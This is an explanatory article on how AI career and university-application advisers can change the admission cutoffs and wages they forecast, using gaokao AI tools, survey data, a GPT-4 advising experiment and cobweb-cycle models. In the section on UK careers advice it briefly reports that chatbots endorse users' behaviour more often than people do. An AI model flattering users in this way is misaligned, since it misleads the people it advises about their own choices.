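# When AI forecasts change the outcomes they predict in human career choices

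## What does it mean for a forecast to change its own outcome?

People choosing a course of study or an occupation have to guess whether a college will admit them, how many employers will be hiring and what the work will pay. Newspapers, school counselors and government statisticians have long supplied forecasts. Many people now ask an AI adviser, either a general chatbot or a tool built to recommend courses and jobs. If enough of them act on its forecast, they can change the admission rate, the number of vacancies or the wage it predicted. Labor economists have studied this problem among students who choose a field for its current wages and graduate to find too many workers in it, and computer scientists have worked out the mathematics of predictions that affect their own outcomes.

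In a hypothetical example, a course has 100 places. Last year 125 people applied and 80 percent of them got in. This year an adviser tells 1,000 people who are considering the course that they have an 80 percent chance of admission, and 320 of them apply. Because the course still has 100 places, only 31 percent get in. The adviser had last year's figures right, and the forecast might well have been right for this year too if nobody had heard it.

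A *performative forecast* changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought the term into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, with examples such as stock-price predictions, which set off trades that move the price. A forecast is *self-defeating* when people's reaction makes it less true, as happened with the forecast of an easy course. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the same effect when a service predicts light traffic on a route and drivers switch to it. A forecast is *self-fulfilling* when the reaction makes it more true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click.

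How far the forecast misses depends on how strongly people react. Suppose that every ten percentage points in the published chance bring in 40 applications. Each forecast the adviser could publish then has an outcome of its own:

| Chance the adviser publishes | People who apply | Applicants who get in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 100% |
| 25% | 100 | 100% |
| 50% | 200 | 50% |
| 80% | 320 | 31% |

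The rule that leads from the left-hand column to the right-hand one is the *reaction function*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write it as y = R(ŷ), where ŷ is the published forecast and y the outcome that follows. The two columns agree at 50 percent, which makes it a *fixed point*, a forecast that equals the outcome it produces. A public forecast can therefore be right in this example, although economists have argued since the 1920s over whether any public forecast of social events can be. Correcting last year's mistake isn't enough to find the fixed point. If the adviser responds to the bad year by publishing 31 percent, 125 people apply and 80 percent of them get in, which is the figure the adviser started with.

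A fixed point guarantees only that the forecast is accurate. With the 50 percent forecast, 100 applicants still don't get a place, and they may include the people the course would have suited best.

### Merton's definition

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the self-fulfilling case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined it as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". In his parable, set in 1932, a rumor spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent, and depositors ruin it by withdrawing their money. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no influence on its orbit. In a footnote, he described the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior so much that it fails to come true.

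Merton required the belief to be false at the outset. That fits the bank, whose accounts somebody could have checked, but it fits career forecasts badly. What nurses will earn in four years is not yet a fact, and it will depend partly on what people expect. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, dealt with this by referring to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if a different one would have created a different reality. The test is then whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. The invented course passes, since a forecast of 50 percent would have brought in 200 applicants instead of 320.

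Biggs also kept a condition he found implicit in Merton, that at least some of the people involved misread the cause. The depositors, for example, think the bank failed because it was weak, not because they withdrew their money. Writers on machine learning mostly drop this condition and count a forecast as self-fulfilling even if everyone understands why it came true. The misreading still matters in practice because it makes the forecaster's track record misleading. Merton wrote that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. If an AI adviser forecast the decline of an occupation and frightened employers and students away from it, the adviser would get an excellent accuracy score for that occupation even though its forecast had contributed to the decline.

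### Entry and demand

Career forecasts act on the world by two routes, and the routes can push in opposite directions.

One way a forecast can change its own outcome is by changing how many people try to enter an occupation. When more people apply for a fixed number of places, each has a smaller chance, an effect called *crowding*, or congestion in the research literature. When more people train for an occupation and employers' demand stays the same, wages fall. A forecast of good chances or good pay is therefore self-defeating when it draws more people in. People almost certainly do respond to what they hear about the future of work. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) reports on young Americans who are giving up office jobs for teaching, health care and the trades. Such reporting shows that some people move, but not how many or whether there are enough of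 them to affect pay.

Gloomy forecasts, by contrast, discourage people from entering an occupation. Thomas Edison said in 1895 that it was only a question of time before motors replaced horses in the cities, but commercial trucks took another twenty years or so to become widespread, as Sarah O'Connor recalled in The Straits Times' *If you think your profession is dying, it could soon be gone* (2026). Meanwhile, young men had to decide whether to become teamsters, the drivers of horse-drawn wagons. In *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024) studied teamsters along with occupations under threat from computers. In the threatened occupations, employment fell, the workforce aged and wages rose. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption*, attributes this to workers demanding extra pay to enter a job that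 may soon vanish.

The teamsters also show why it is risky to call a forecast self-defeating without naming the quantity it predicts. By staying away from the trade, young men made a forecast of fewer teamsters more accurate and a forecast of lower earnings for teamsters less accurate.

The other way a forecast can change its outcome is through demand, meaning everyone who decides how many places and jobs there will be. If the college in the earlier example sees the 320 applications coming and opens 156 more places, it can admit 256 people, and 80 percent of applicants get in after all. The applicants and the advice are the same, but the forecast fulfills itself because the college reacted too.

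Employers and investors can also affect wages and vacancies by acting on forecasts. Lee (2026), in *Position*, observes that firms decide whether to invest in AI, and investors decide how to price companies, based on its expected effects. Lee warns that overconfident forecasts can misguide policy or set off sharp market reactions. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*, drew on a survey of executives to argue that companies are already cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might soon be able to do. In a newspaper essay that Fortune (2026) reported on, the economist Robert Shiller warned more generally that when millions of people base their decisions on negative expectations, they can help bring about what they fear. According to Cirrone (2026), in *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling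 prophecy*, Shiller considers these fears warranted but wants people to temper them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Biggs's counterfactual is hard to apply to a layoff, because an executive who wanted to cut costs anyway may cite AI as a respectable reason, in which case the layoff would have happened under a different forecast too. Employers also don't all expect cuts. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that when the consultancy KPMG asked chief executives of large US companies about their plans for 2026, 9 percent planned to reduce their workforce because of AI, 36 percent expected no change and 55 percent expected to hire more. Surveys of intentions are weak evidence of what firms will do, but they are a reason not to assume that employers will amplify every forecast of decline.

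When both routes operate at once, the effect on employment in a simple supply-and-demand model is fairly clear, but the effect on pay is ambiguous. If people widely believe that an occupation is shrinking, students stay away and employers stop creating posts. Both responses lower employment, but a shortage of workers raises pay while a shortage of vacancies lowers it. A forecast of growth reverses these effects. The effect on pay can also change over time, because an employer can freeze hiring within weeks, while a student who changes plans today may not reach the labor market for years. A wage forecast can therefore look self-fulfilling at first and turn out self-defeating later.

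### Forecasts about persons and about markets

A forecast can be about one person, such as "Your chance of admission is 80 percent," or about a market, such as "Nurses will earn $80,000 in four years." To the person who hears them, both look like facts that their own decisions can't change, and for one person that is very nearly correct. If 200 people have applied for 100 places, one more applicant lowers the chance of admission from 50 percent to 49.8.

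In the labor market, a single choice matters even less. Imagine an occupation with a million workers earning $80,000 a year, and assume for illustration that a workforce 1 percent larger lowers pay by half a percent. One additional worker then costs each of the others about four cents a year. Now suppose a million people consult the same adviser, and one in ten acts on its forecast and enters the occupation. This fraction of choosers who act on the forecast is the *follower share*. The workforce grows by 10 percent, and pay falls by about 5 percent, or $4,000 a year. Each of the 100,000 entrants could reasonably take the forecast as given, but it failed because they all acted on it.

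A personal forecast also includes a market forecast. Someone's chance of admission depends on their grades and on how many others apply, so an adviser that calculates it from last year's records assumes, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should, that as many people will apply this year. Each forecast could seem reasonable on its own, but the problem appears when they are added up. If an adviser gives each of 1,000 people an 80 percent chance of getting into a course with 100 places, and they all apply, it has forecast 800 admissions.

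Hardt and Mendler-Dünner see machine learning as a break from older economics, in which a single central forecast about the whole economy could change events. A machine learning model makes many individual predictions, each of which changes what one person does, and the changes add up. An AI career adviser mostly fits this newer pattern. It could affect the market for nurses through its conversations with individual people, without ever publishing a statement about that market.

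Some forecasts change a single person's outcome with no crowd involved. Merton's second example was a student so convinced of failing an exam that he worries instead of studying. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that predicts a borrower will default and charges a higher interest rate for the risk, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example in which the forecast prevents the outcome it predicts. A hospital model flags a patient as likely to return, so the staff arrange extra care and the patient stays well. Career advice can also change an individual's outcome, as when an applicant hears "10 percent" and gives up, reducing a small chance to zero. This would happen even if the adviser had only one user, whereas crowding and falling wages depend on how many others get the same advice.

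### What an AI adviser changes

Newspapers have printed lists of promising careers for generations, and counselors have steered pupils toward them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that public forecasts undermine themselves, had in mind forecasts published with what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "authority and reach". A newspaper reaches many readers but must give them all the same list, while a counselor can tailor advice but only for a limited number of pupils. A widely used AI adviser can tailor advice for a large number of people. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), a benchmark of language models' labor-market predictions, notes in its conclusion that the public is moving toward such systems for advice on jobs and money.

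The tailoring could help or harm. An adviser that talks to all 1,000 applicants could in principle send them to different courses, which no newspaper can do. It could also give them all the same recommendation in 1,000 different wordings, and the personal tone would then hide how many others had received it. People who read a magazine's list of the ten best careers know that others have read it too, but someone who has just discussed their own grades and interests with a chatbot has much less reason to think of other applicants, and so is more likely to misunderstand why the course turns out to be full.

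A company that updates its model can change the advice to all its users at about the same time, while a newspaper's ranking may come out once a year. This speed could be an advantage for short-lived choices. An adviser that can see running totals of applications could lower its forecast before the deadline, while people still had time to apply elsewhere. But a student two years into a degree can do much less with a revised forecast.

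Separate advisers may also agree because they draw on the same material. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) compared estimates of how exposed each occupation is to automation by AI. Their own measure, built from records of how people use Claude and ChatGPT, had a correlation of 0.89 with another based on Claude usage, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Three older measures, based respectively on patents, the abilities of machine learning and known obstacles to automation, agreed very little with each other or with the newer ones. So the advice a student gets can depend heavily on the data behind it, and advisers that use the same data will tend to steer people toward the same careers.

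Steele and Cruz respond to the disagreement by averaging five of the measures to give career seekers and their counselors a clearer signal. In their ranking, jobs in healthcare practice have the best balance of high pay and low exposure. Averaging is a sensible way for one reader to reduce the risk of relying on a single bad estimate. But if every adviser used the same average, the differences between measures that now lead people into different occupations would disappear along with the errors. The ranking uses median salaries from 2022, so its pay figures will stay the same however many readers train for healthcare.

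## How many people choose with AI, and do the advisers agree?

If AI advice crowds people into the same choices, China's university admissions are a likely place for it to happen. Millions of applicants choose among the same programs within a few weeks, each program has limited places, and several large companies offer free AI advice on what to pick. In 2026, 12.9 million people registered for the national entrance exam, the *gaokao*, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026).

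### How applicants choose programs

Applicants take the exam in June and learn their scores a few weeks later. Provinces publish tables that convert each score into a rank among their candidates. In Guangdong in 2025, 640 points in the physics track meant rank 6,295, according to the investigation *很多人“AI一键生成高考志愿”，专家紧急提醒* (2026) by the newspaper 南方都市报 (Southern Metropolis Daily). Applicants then have a short time to submit a list of choices. China has more than 3,000 colleges, and recent reforms have lengthened the list to several dozen entries, according to *让AI帮填高考志愿火了！* (2026) by the Guangdong news service 南方+ (Nanfang Plus).

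In outline, the province takes applicants in rank order, starting from the top, and assigns each person to the first choice on their list that still has room. The rank of the last person admitted to a program is its cutoff for that year. Applicants can look up last year's cutoffs but not this year's, so they usually spread their choices over three tiers. "Reach" choices had a cutoff somewhat better than the applicant's rank, "match" choices had one close to it, and "safety" choices had one comfortably below it. Someone who misses every choice drops out of that round and has to compete for leftover places or enter a less selective round.

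This makes it easy for a popular forecast to change a cutoff. In 2025, the computer science program at South China University of Technology admitted Guangdong applicants down to rank 8,015. An adviser that relies on this figure would call the program a match for someone ranked 7,900. Suppose it gives the same answer to a few hundred people with slightly better ranks, and they put this program first instead of others. The places might then run out at rank 7,600, and the applicant ranked 7,900 would not get in. A long list of choices limits the harm, because this applicant gets the next choice that has room. But if the adviser also suggested the same next choices to everyone, those would fill up early too.

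### The free tools

Families used to get this kind of help from teachers, relatives or paid consultants. Consultants charge from a few thousand yuan to well over 10,000, and Alibaba product manager Zheng Sishou told Nanfang Plus that fewer than 5 percent of families hire one. By 2025, Alibaba's search app Quark, the search company Baidu and ByteDance's video platform Douyin all offered AI application assistants. Alibaba gave out nearly 13 million AI application reports that year, according to the columnist 版君's commentary *1290万考生，命运交给AI的第一个夏天* (2026).

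In June 2026, the companies launched new services, all of them free, which Zhang (2026) lists in *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao*. Alibaba's chatbot Qwen launched an agent to guide applicants through the whole process, Tencent's Yuanbao added one with the company's QQ Browser, Baidu added a gaokao section to its Wenxin assistant, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao opened an application service. The education ministry relaunched its Sunshine Gaokao website the same month, with AI recommendations based on admissions records in 31 provincial-level regions.

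An applicant typically enters their province, exam subjects, score and rank, and may add preferences about cities or careers. Qwen produces a report of 15 to 40 pages with reach, match and safety choices, past admission trends and notes on job prospects. Tencent told Nanfang Plus that its agent uses nearly 12 years of admissions data. These records are a reasonable starting point for an adviser, but they all come from years when fewer applicants used AI.

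Baidu also has data on the current year. DoNews' *百度发布高考数据* (2026) reports that Baidu's service draws on its users' search records, which Baidu presents as a sign of candidates' real decisions. An adviser could use such data to see that a program is becoming popular before its cutoff rises. The data could also make the problem worse if the adviser treated popularity as a reason to recommend the program.

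### Ninety-two million users for 12.9 million candidates

Xinhua, citing media reports, put the number of people who used Baidu's assistant on June 25, 2025 at more than 10 million. For 2026, Zhang quotes a forecast from the market researcher iiMedia that AI application tools would have more than 92 million users. Baidu's own figures come from DoNews and Tencent's from Nanfang Plus, while 网易智能's *AI填志愿成新趋势* (2026), a report from the news portal NetEase, gives Alibaba's. The companies count different things:

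| Service and date | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All Baidu gaokao services, to June 25, 2026 | Users | 250 million |
| Baidu's AI application assistant, to June 25, 2026 | Users | 15 million |
| Alibaba's Qwen, to July 8, 2026 | Users who asked about applications and related matters | Over 40 million |
| Alibaba's Qwen, to July 8, 2026 | Free application reports | 23 million |
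| Tencent's Yuanbao, to the second day of results | Answers to application questions | Nearly 80 million |
| All AI application tools in 2026, iiMedia's forecast | Users | Over 92 million |

The forecast amounts to about seven users for every candidate. Parents account for some of the extra users because many do the research themselves, but every candidate plus two parents each would total only 39 million people. The other users may include relatives, teachers and pupils who won't take the exam for another year or two. Some people are probably counted several times because they use several services. *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) describes a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who consulted several chatbots for his son. A sum of each company's users would count the driver more than once and might not include his son.

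The figure of 92 million shows that the tools are very popular, but it's a poor guide to how many applicants get AI advice. A more useful figure from iiMedia is that 78.4 percent of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draw up a plan, which would be about 10 million people. Zhang doesn't explain how iiMedia chose its respondents, though, and an online survey could easily over-represent people who already like such tools. The companies also have a commercial reason to publish the biggest number they can, and Baidu's total for all its services is almost 17 times the number who used its AI assistant. Even so, with 23 million reports from Alibaba alone, it seems likely that most candidates' families consulted at least one AI tool in 2026.

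The number of direct users may also understate the reach of AI advice, because some human consultants use the same tools. *高考志愿咨询师九成用AI，其中六成是千问* (2026), from the news site Guancha (观察者网), reports a survey in which more than 90 percent of paid application consultants used AI, and 60 percent of these mentioned Qwen. The survey is weak evidence on its own because the education platform that ran it is unnamed. But Nanfang Plus describes an exposé by the state broadcaster CCTV of an agency that charged families 4,980 to 12,980 yuan for plans that came from free AI models. A family that pays a consultant for a second opinion on an AI's advice could therefore get the same AI-generated advice again.

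### Students in the United States and Britain

In the United States, no single exam rank decides who gets into college, and fewer students seem to use AI when applying. EAB, a company that helps colleges recruit, surveyed 5,095 high school students in October and November 2025 for its report *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026). Forty-six percent had used AI tools to gather information about colleges, up from 26 percent that spring. Only 7 percent named AI among their one or two most trusted sources, up from 3 percent.

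EAB also asked whether AI had changed which colleges students were considering. About a third had discovered a college through AI, 34 percent had become more interested in one because of AI research, and 18 percent had removed one from their list. These are among the most direct figures on whether people act on AI advice, but they may not cover all the students surveyed. EAB presents them alongside a question that it put only to students who use AI in their search. If they have the same base, the 18 percent who dropped a college would be about 8 percent of all the students. Students who became more interested in a college may not have applied to it, and the survey can't show whether those who dropped one would otherwise have applied. Women made up 72 percent of the sample, and EAB sells services to make colleges more visible to AI systems, so it benefits if colleges believe that AI matters.

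*AI Gains Ground as a College-Search Tool for Parents* (Walsh, 2026) reports that about a third of the more than 2,500 parents EAB surveyed in April and May 2026 used AI to find and sort information about colleges. When asked which sources helped most, 53 percent named colleges' in-person events and 11 percent named AI tools.

Nearly a fifth of UK students and graduates have used ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot for careers advice, according to the Prospects Early Careers Survey, cited in *AI is already giving careers advice* (Pearce-Higgins, 2026). Pearce-Higgins, a co-founder of the company Rodeo, wants careers services to adopt AI but worries about flattery, citing a Stanford study in which chatbots endorsed users' behavior 50 percent more often than people did. Flattery would make for bad advice, but it might also limit crowding, because a chatbot that endorses whatever career each person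 already had in mind won't move many people into the same one.

### From consulting to acting

None of these surveys measures the follower share, because someone can consult an AI tool and ignore it, or follow advice to do what they would have done anyway. Only people who choose differently because of the advice can change a cutoff or a wage. The students in EAB's survey who give up a major because they expect AI to take the jobs are a separate group, since they are reacting to the technology and may not have asked it for advice.

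Interviews with Chinese families suggest that many treat the tools as a first step. A student in Tianjin told Xinhua that she would use AI to find universities that matched her rank, but would trust her teachers or parents if they disagreed with it. A parent told Zhang much the same, and another said he wouldn't dare to rely on AI for something so important. But Nanfang Plus interviewed a student from a mountain village in Guizhou who had used AI tools to assess her interests and screen colleges, and went on to study chemical engineering. Reporters choose such people because they make good examples, so these interviews don't show which response is typical.

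A tool can also influence people who don't simply obey it. The student in Tianjin plans to make the final decision with other people, but if she follows her plan, they will be discussing universities that an AI tool picked out. This influence could reduce or increase crowding. The driver in He's article said that his family had previously known only about universities near home, in Shanxi province, and was now looking across the country. If AI makes many such families aware of more colleges, applicants could spread out. They could also converge on the same famous cities; this driver's son hoped to study in Shenzhen.

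An experiment at the University of California, Berkeley tested whether AI advice changes what human advisors recommend. Lekan and Pardos (2025), in *AI-Augmented Advising*, asked 33 students who hadn't yet chosen a major about their interests, career ideas, and favorite and least favorite classes. They gave the answers and a list of 111 majors to a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which recommended one major for each student. They also gave the answers to 25 of the university's advisors, who saw GPT-4's recommendation before making their own in 16 cases and afterward in the other 17.

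GPT-4 and the advisors picked the same major for 11 of the 33 students. Agreement was 38 percent when advisors saw the AI recommendation first and 29 percent when they didn't, but chance could easily produce that difference in so small a sample. The advisors rated GPT-4's recommendations and explanations 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, even though they usually chose a different major, often in a related field. Students never saw the recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have followed them.

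The individual recommendations are more useful for judging crowding. GPT-4 recommended computer science to 10 of the 33 students. The human advisors recommended it to three, and a joint program in computer science, electrical engineering and business to another three. The advisors named 23 majors overall, while GPT-4 named 14. Two advisors complained that GPT-4 had recommended a major already in high demand.

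Part of the difference arises because there were 25 advisors and only one GPT-4. One advisor thought bioengineering was a good recommendation but admitted that it had "totally slipped my mind" because the advisor worked with students from another school of the university. Advisors who each overlook different options will spread students more widely than a single model that omits the same options every time. But the advisors had a favorite too, data science, which they recommended six times, twice as often as GPT-4 did. GPT-4's choices also depended on details of the prompt. When Lekan and Pardos added the student's gender, ethnicity and whether a parent worked in science or technology, 10 of the 33 recommendations changed, but the rate of agreement with the advisors stayed the same.

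### Do the Chinese tools send people the same way?

Xu Qicheng, a high school teacher in China's Anhui province who has guided applicants for years, told Beijing Daily (北京日报) that most people use the same few AI programs, so students with equal scores get almost the same advice. He warned in *AI“一键生成”最优高考志愿？* (2026) that applicants would crowd into the same choices and more of them would end up without a place. The Hunan newspaper Sanxiang Metropolis Daily (三湘都市报) warned in the headline of *扎堆用AI填志愿或致报考撞车AI填报志愿五条实用建议* (2026) that students using AI might apply for the same places. The Singapore broadcaster CNA also reported that experts expected a surge in similar applications, in *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026).

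The evidence is weaker than the number of articles suggests. Nanfang Plus repeats Xu's warning in nearly the same words, without naming him, and neither it nor Beijing Daily gives cutoff figures to support the warning. To show that AI advice had moved cutoffs, researchers would have to compare programs that the tools often recommended with similar programs that they rarely recommended, before and after the tools became popular. They would also have to account for changes in the number of places and for subjects becoming more or less popular for reasons unrelated to AI.

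The makers of the tools reply that their advice is personal. Zheng, the Alibaba manager, told Nanfang Plus that two applicants with the same score, subjects and province will get completely different answers if their needs and preferences differ. Qwen's questions cover personality, strengths and preferences such as staying close to home. Chen Hao, who teaches artificial intelligence at Xidian University in Xi'an, agreed that this could prevent some of the crowding. It probably helps, but many applicants share the same preferences. If half the applicants at a given rank want to study computer science in a big city, a tool that tailors its advice to each of them will still give them similar lists. To prevent crowding, it would have to account for how many other people it had sent to each program.

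A test by three reporters from the state news agency Xinhua seems to contradict Xu. For *AI填高考志愿，靠谱吗？* (李, 周 and 赵, 2025), they posed as a candidate and gave several AI tools the same request. In the tools' recommendations, only two of the nine universities across the reach, match and safety tiers overlapped. A year later, a mother told Beijing Daily that she had bought several application services, and that their plans differed so much that she hesitated to submit any of them.

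Whether two shared universities out of nine is a low overlap depends on how many would have suited the candidate. If 40 would have, two tools that each picked nine of them at random would share two on average, and three tools would all share about half a university. The reporters mention "several" tools, so the overlap may have been larger than chance would produce. They also tested only one invented candidate.

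More importantly, the reporters asked whether several tools give one applicant the same list, while Xu mainly asked whether many applicants get the same list because they use the same few tools. Both can be right. Suppose 900 applicants have similar ranks, and 300 use each of three tools whose lists have nothing in common. A program on one of the lists could still attract 300 applicants. Disagreement between tools spreads applicants out, but not by much if most of them use the same tool, and Qwen alone reported over 40 million users.

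Some of the disagreement also comes from mistakes. In June 2026, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily tested several smaller apps by posing as a Guangdong candidate with 640 points who wanted to study computer science. One app suggested Peking University, with a 41 percent chance of admission. The university's cutoff the year before had been 689 points, or rank 105, while a score of 640 would have ranked 6,295th. Another app listed South China University of Technology's cutoff for computer science as 616 points when it had been 635. 李 and colleagues had found similar problems in 2025. Some tools displayed notes saying that they lacked recent admissions data or had taken information from unverified videos.

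A tool with wrong cutoffs will give different advice from one with the right cutoffs, so the tools should become more alike as companies correct their data. Sanxiang Metropolis Daily advises applicants to use several tools, beware of similar algorithms, and check every plan against the education ministry's own service. Checking is sensible for any one family, because a student can lose a place over a wrong cutoff, but like averaging the measures of AI exposure, it also removes some of the variety.

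### Shared errors across language models

Tools might also agree because the language models behind them tend to give similar answers, even if different companies built them. Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether using different models solves the problem. It looks at questions that two models both got wrong, because two good models will agree on many correct answers anyway.

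One collection of test results covers 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a larger collection with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

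This is a reason to doubt that competition between AI companies will keep advice varied as models improve. But recommending a university from thousands is very different from choosing one of three wrong answers, so it isn't proof. The Chinese tools also combine a language model with their own databases and rules for building a list, which may explain why the Xinhua reporters found so little overlap.

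In another part of the study, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a labor market. Each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random. Some of this gap is legitimate, because the firms were all filling the same job and good models should agree on who is unsuitable. But the models also shared errors, meaning that their ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction. A career adviser does much the same task in reverse, finding jobs for a person. If models from different companies agree about who fits which job, they could send the same kinds of people to the same vacancies.

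Kim and colleagues also cite Raghavan's (2024) model of a competition in which players benefit both from being accurate and from being different from the others. In this competition, a player can do better by using a different language model from its rivals, or by adding randomness to the answers, than by using the most accurate language model available. Similarly, a tool that predicts last year's cutoffs slightly less well may serve an applicant better if few others with similar ranks use it. But giving up too much accuracy doesn't help. The app that suggested Peking University to a candidate ranked 6,295 gave different advice from the others, but the candidate could not have got in.

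## Why do training delays cause shortages and gluts?

Students who misjudge the pay in an occupation may not find out until the end of a four-year course, whereas college applicants who misjudge an admissions cutoff find out within weeks. By the time the first students finish their course, three more classes have begun training on the same forecast. Because of this delay, wages can keep swinging for decades after a single disturbance, even if employers' demand never changes.

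### From potatoes to engineers

Economists first explained such swings in farming. Farmers decide how much to plant before they know what the crop will sell for. If potatoes are scarce and expensive this year and farmers expect the price to last, they plant more, and the large crop pushes the price down. Farmers then plant less, and potatoes become scarce again. This alternation of shortage and glut is called a *cobweb cycle* because prices and quantities trace a pattern like a cobweb on a supply-and-demand diagram.

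Poitras (2023), in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*, traces the explanation to three economists who published it in 1930, apparently independently. One of them, Umberto Ricci, was responding to the American economist Henry Moore, who thought the potato market would return to equilibrium after a disturbance. Ricci found that, under Moore's own estimates of supply and demand, each price swing would be about 14 percent larger than the last, but that a slight change in the supply curve would make the swings shrink.

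*A Classificatory Note on the Determinateness of Equilibrium* (Kaldor, 1934) introduced the name "cobweb theorem", and *The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938) set out when it applies. Producers must expect today's price to continue and believe that their own output won't affect it. Production must take at least one full period, and the price must then adjust to the supply that arrives.

Students choosing an occupation can face the same conditions. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) uses the founding of NASA in 1958 as an example of a sudden rise in demand for engineers. Engineers take time to train, so wages jump and employers complain of a shortage for about four years. The high wages attract more students. When they graduate, wages drop, people talk of a glut and enrollment falls, which leads to the next shortage.

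### An example with numbers

Imagine an occupation that takes four years to train for. Let w be the starting wage in thousands of dollars, and E the number of people who enter each year, in thousands. Employers' demand is

w = 140 − 4E

so every additional thousand entrants lower the wage by $4,000. The number who enter depends on the wage they expected when they chose the course:

E = 15 + d × (expected wage − 80)

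Here d is *responsiveness*, the number of additional people who enter each year for each $1 rise in the wage they expect. If d is 0.2, a $1,000 rise in the expected wage leads 200 more people to enter each year. The market is in equilibrium when people expect a wage of $80,000, because 15,000 people then enter and the actual wage is also $80,000.

Now suppose that some colleges had to suspend their courses, and for four years only 12,500 people a year graduate. The wage rises to $90,000. Students have *naive expectations*, which means they assume that the wage at graduation will equal the wage today. They therefore choose as if they would earn $90,000, and the four classes that choose during the shortage all graduate into a glut:

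| Years | Entrants a year, d = 0.2 | Wage, d = 0.2 | Entrants a year, d = 0.3 | Wage, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 12,500 | $90,000 | 12,500 | $90,000 |
| 5–8 | 17,000 | $72,000 | 18,000 | $68,000 |
| 9–12 | 13,400 | $86,400 | 11,400 | $94,400 |
| 13–16 | 16,300 | $74,900 | 19,300 | $62,700 |

The wage gradually settles at $80,000 with the lower responsiveness, but each swing is larger than the last with the higher one. In both cases, every class that expects an unusually high wage gets an unusually low one, and vice versa.

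The slope of demand, b, is 4 here, and d is the responsiveness of entry to the expected wage. If people expect a wage x above equilibrium, dx more of them enter, which pushes the wage b × dx below equilibrium. A gap of x therefore becomes a gap of −bdx one training period later, so the wage alternates between high and low. The swings shrink if bd is below 1, stay the same size if it is exactly 1, and grow if it is above 1. When b is 4, the dividing line is d = 0.25.

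Economists usually express responsiveness as an elasticity, the percentage by which supply rises when the wage rises by 1 percent. Near the equilibrium in this example, a d of 0.2 is an elasticity of about 1.1 and a d of 0.3 is about 1.6, and the swings grow when the elasticity is above 1.33. *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor and Elasticities of Supply* puts the elasticity of supply to specific professions at about 2 to 3, which would make the swings in the example grow. They might not grow in a real profession where employers would hire many more people at a slightly lower wage, because b would be small and the market could absorb a large class.

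### How accurate wage figures can make the cycle worse

Suppose an AI adviser tells everyone who asks what the occupation pays today. Students were already assuming that today's wage would last, so the adviser hasn't changed their forecast. But it may inform people who would never have looked up the wage, or make others confident enough to act on it. If this raises responsiveness from 0.2 to 0.3, a cycle that would have faded grows instead. For that increase, the adviser would need to bring in only 1,000 more people a year in the first round, 18,000 instead of 17,000.

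This is only a possibility, because the surveys of students' AI use don't measure responsiveness. It still shows why better data on current wages wouldn't solve the problem. The adviser's $90,000 figure was correct, but treating it as a forecast was a mistake.

Wages can swing even more when students expect the latest trend to continue. In 1947, the economist Richard Goodwin proposed a rule in which people forecast a price by adding a fraction of its last change to its latest value. Suppose students add half of the last change, and d is only 0.2. When the wage rises from $80,000 to $90,000, they expect $95,000, and so many enter that the wage falls to $68,000. The next students expect $57,000, and so few enter that the wage rises to $98,400. The same market would have settled if students had expected the current wage to last.

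### What happens when people forecast better

The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?*, recommends averaging an occupation's past wages, adjusted for inflation. This advice still works if everybody follows it. In the example with d at 0.3, if students averaged the current wage with the one from four years earlier, the wage would go from $90,000 to $74,000, $77,600 and $85,000, and then settle. But an average takes longer to reflect a lasting change, such as a permanent rise in demand.

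Marc Nerlove analyzed a similar rule in 1958, now known as *adaptive expectations*. People compare their last forecast with what happened and correct it by a fraction λ of the error. If they expected a wage x above equilibrium, the actual wage was bdx below it, so their error was (1 + bd)x. After the correction, their new forecast differs from equilibrium by

[1 − λ(1 + bd)] × x

The market settles if λ(1 + bd) is below 2. When λ is 1, people correct the whole error, as they do under naive expectations, so bd must again be below 1. When λ is one half, bd need only be below 3. With the same λ and d at 0.3, the wage goes from $90,000 to $74,000, then $80,600 and $79,900, so the cycle is practically over after one glut.

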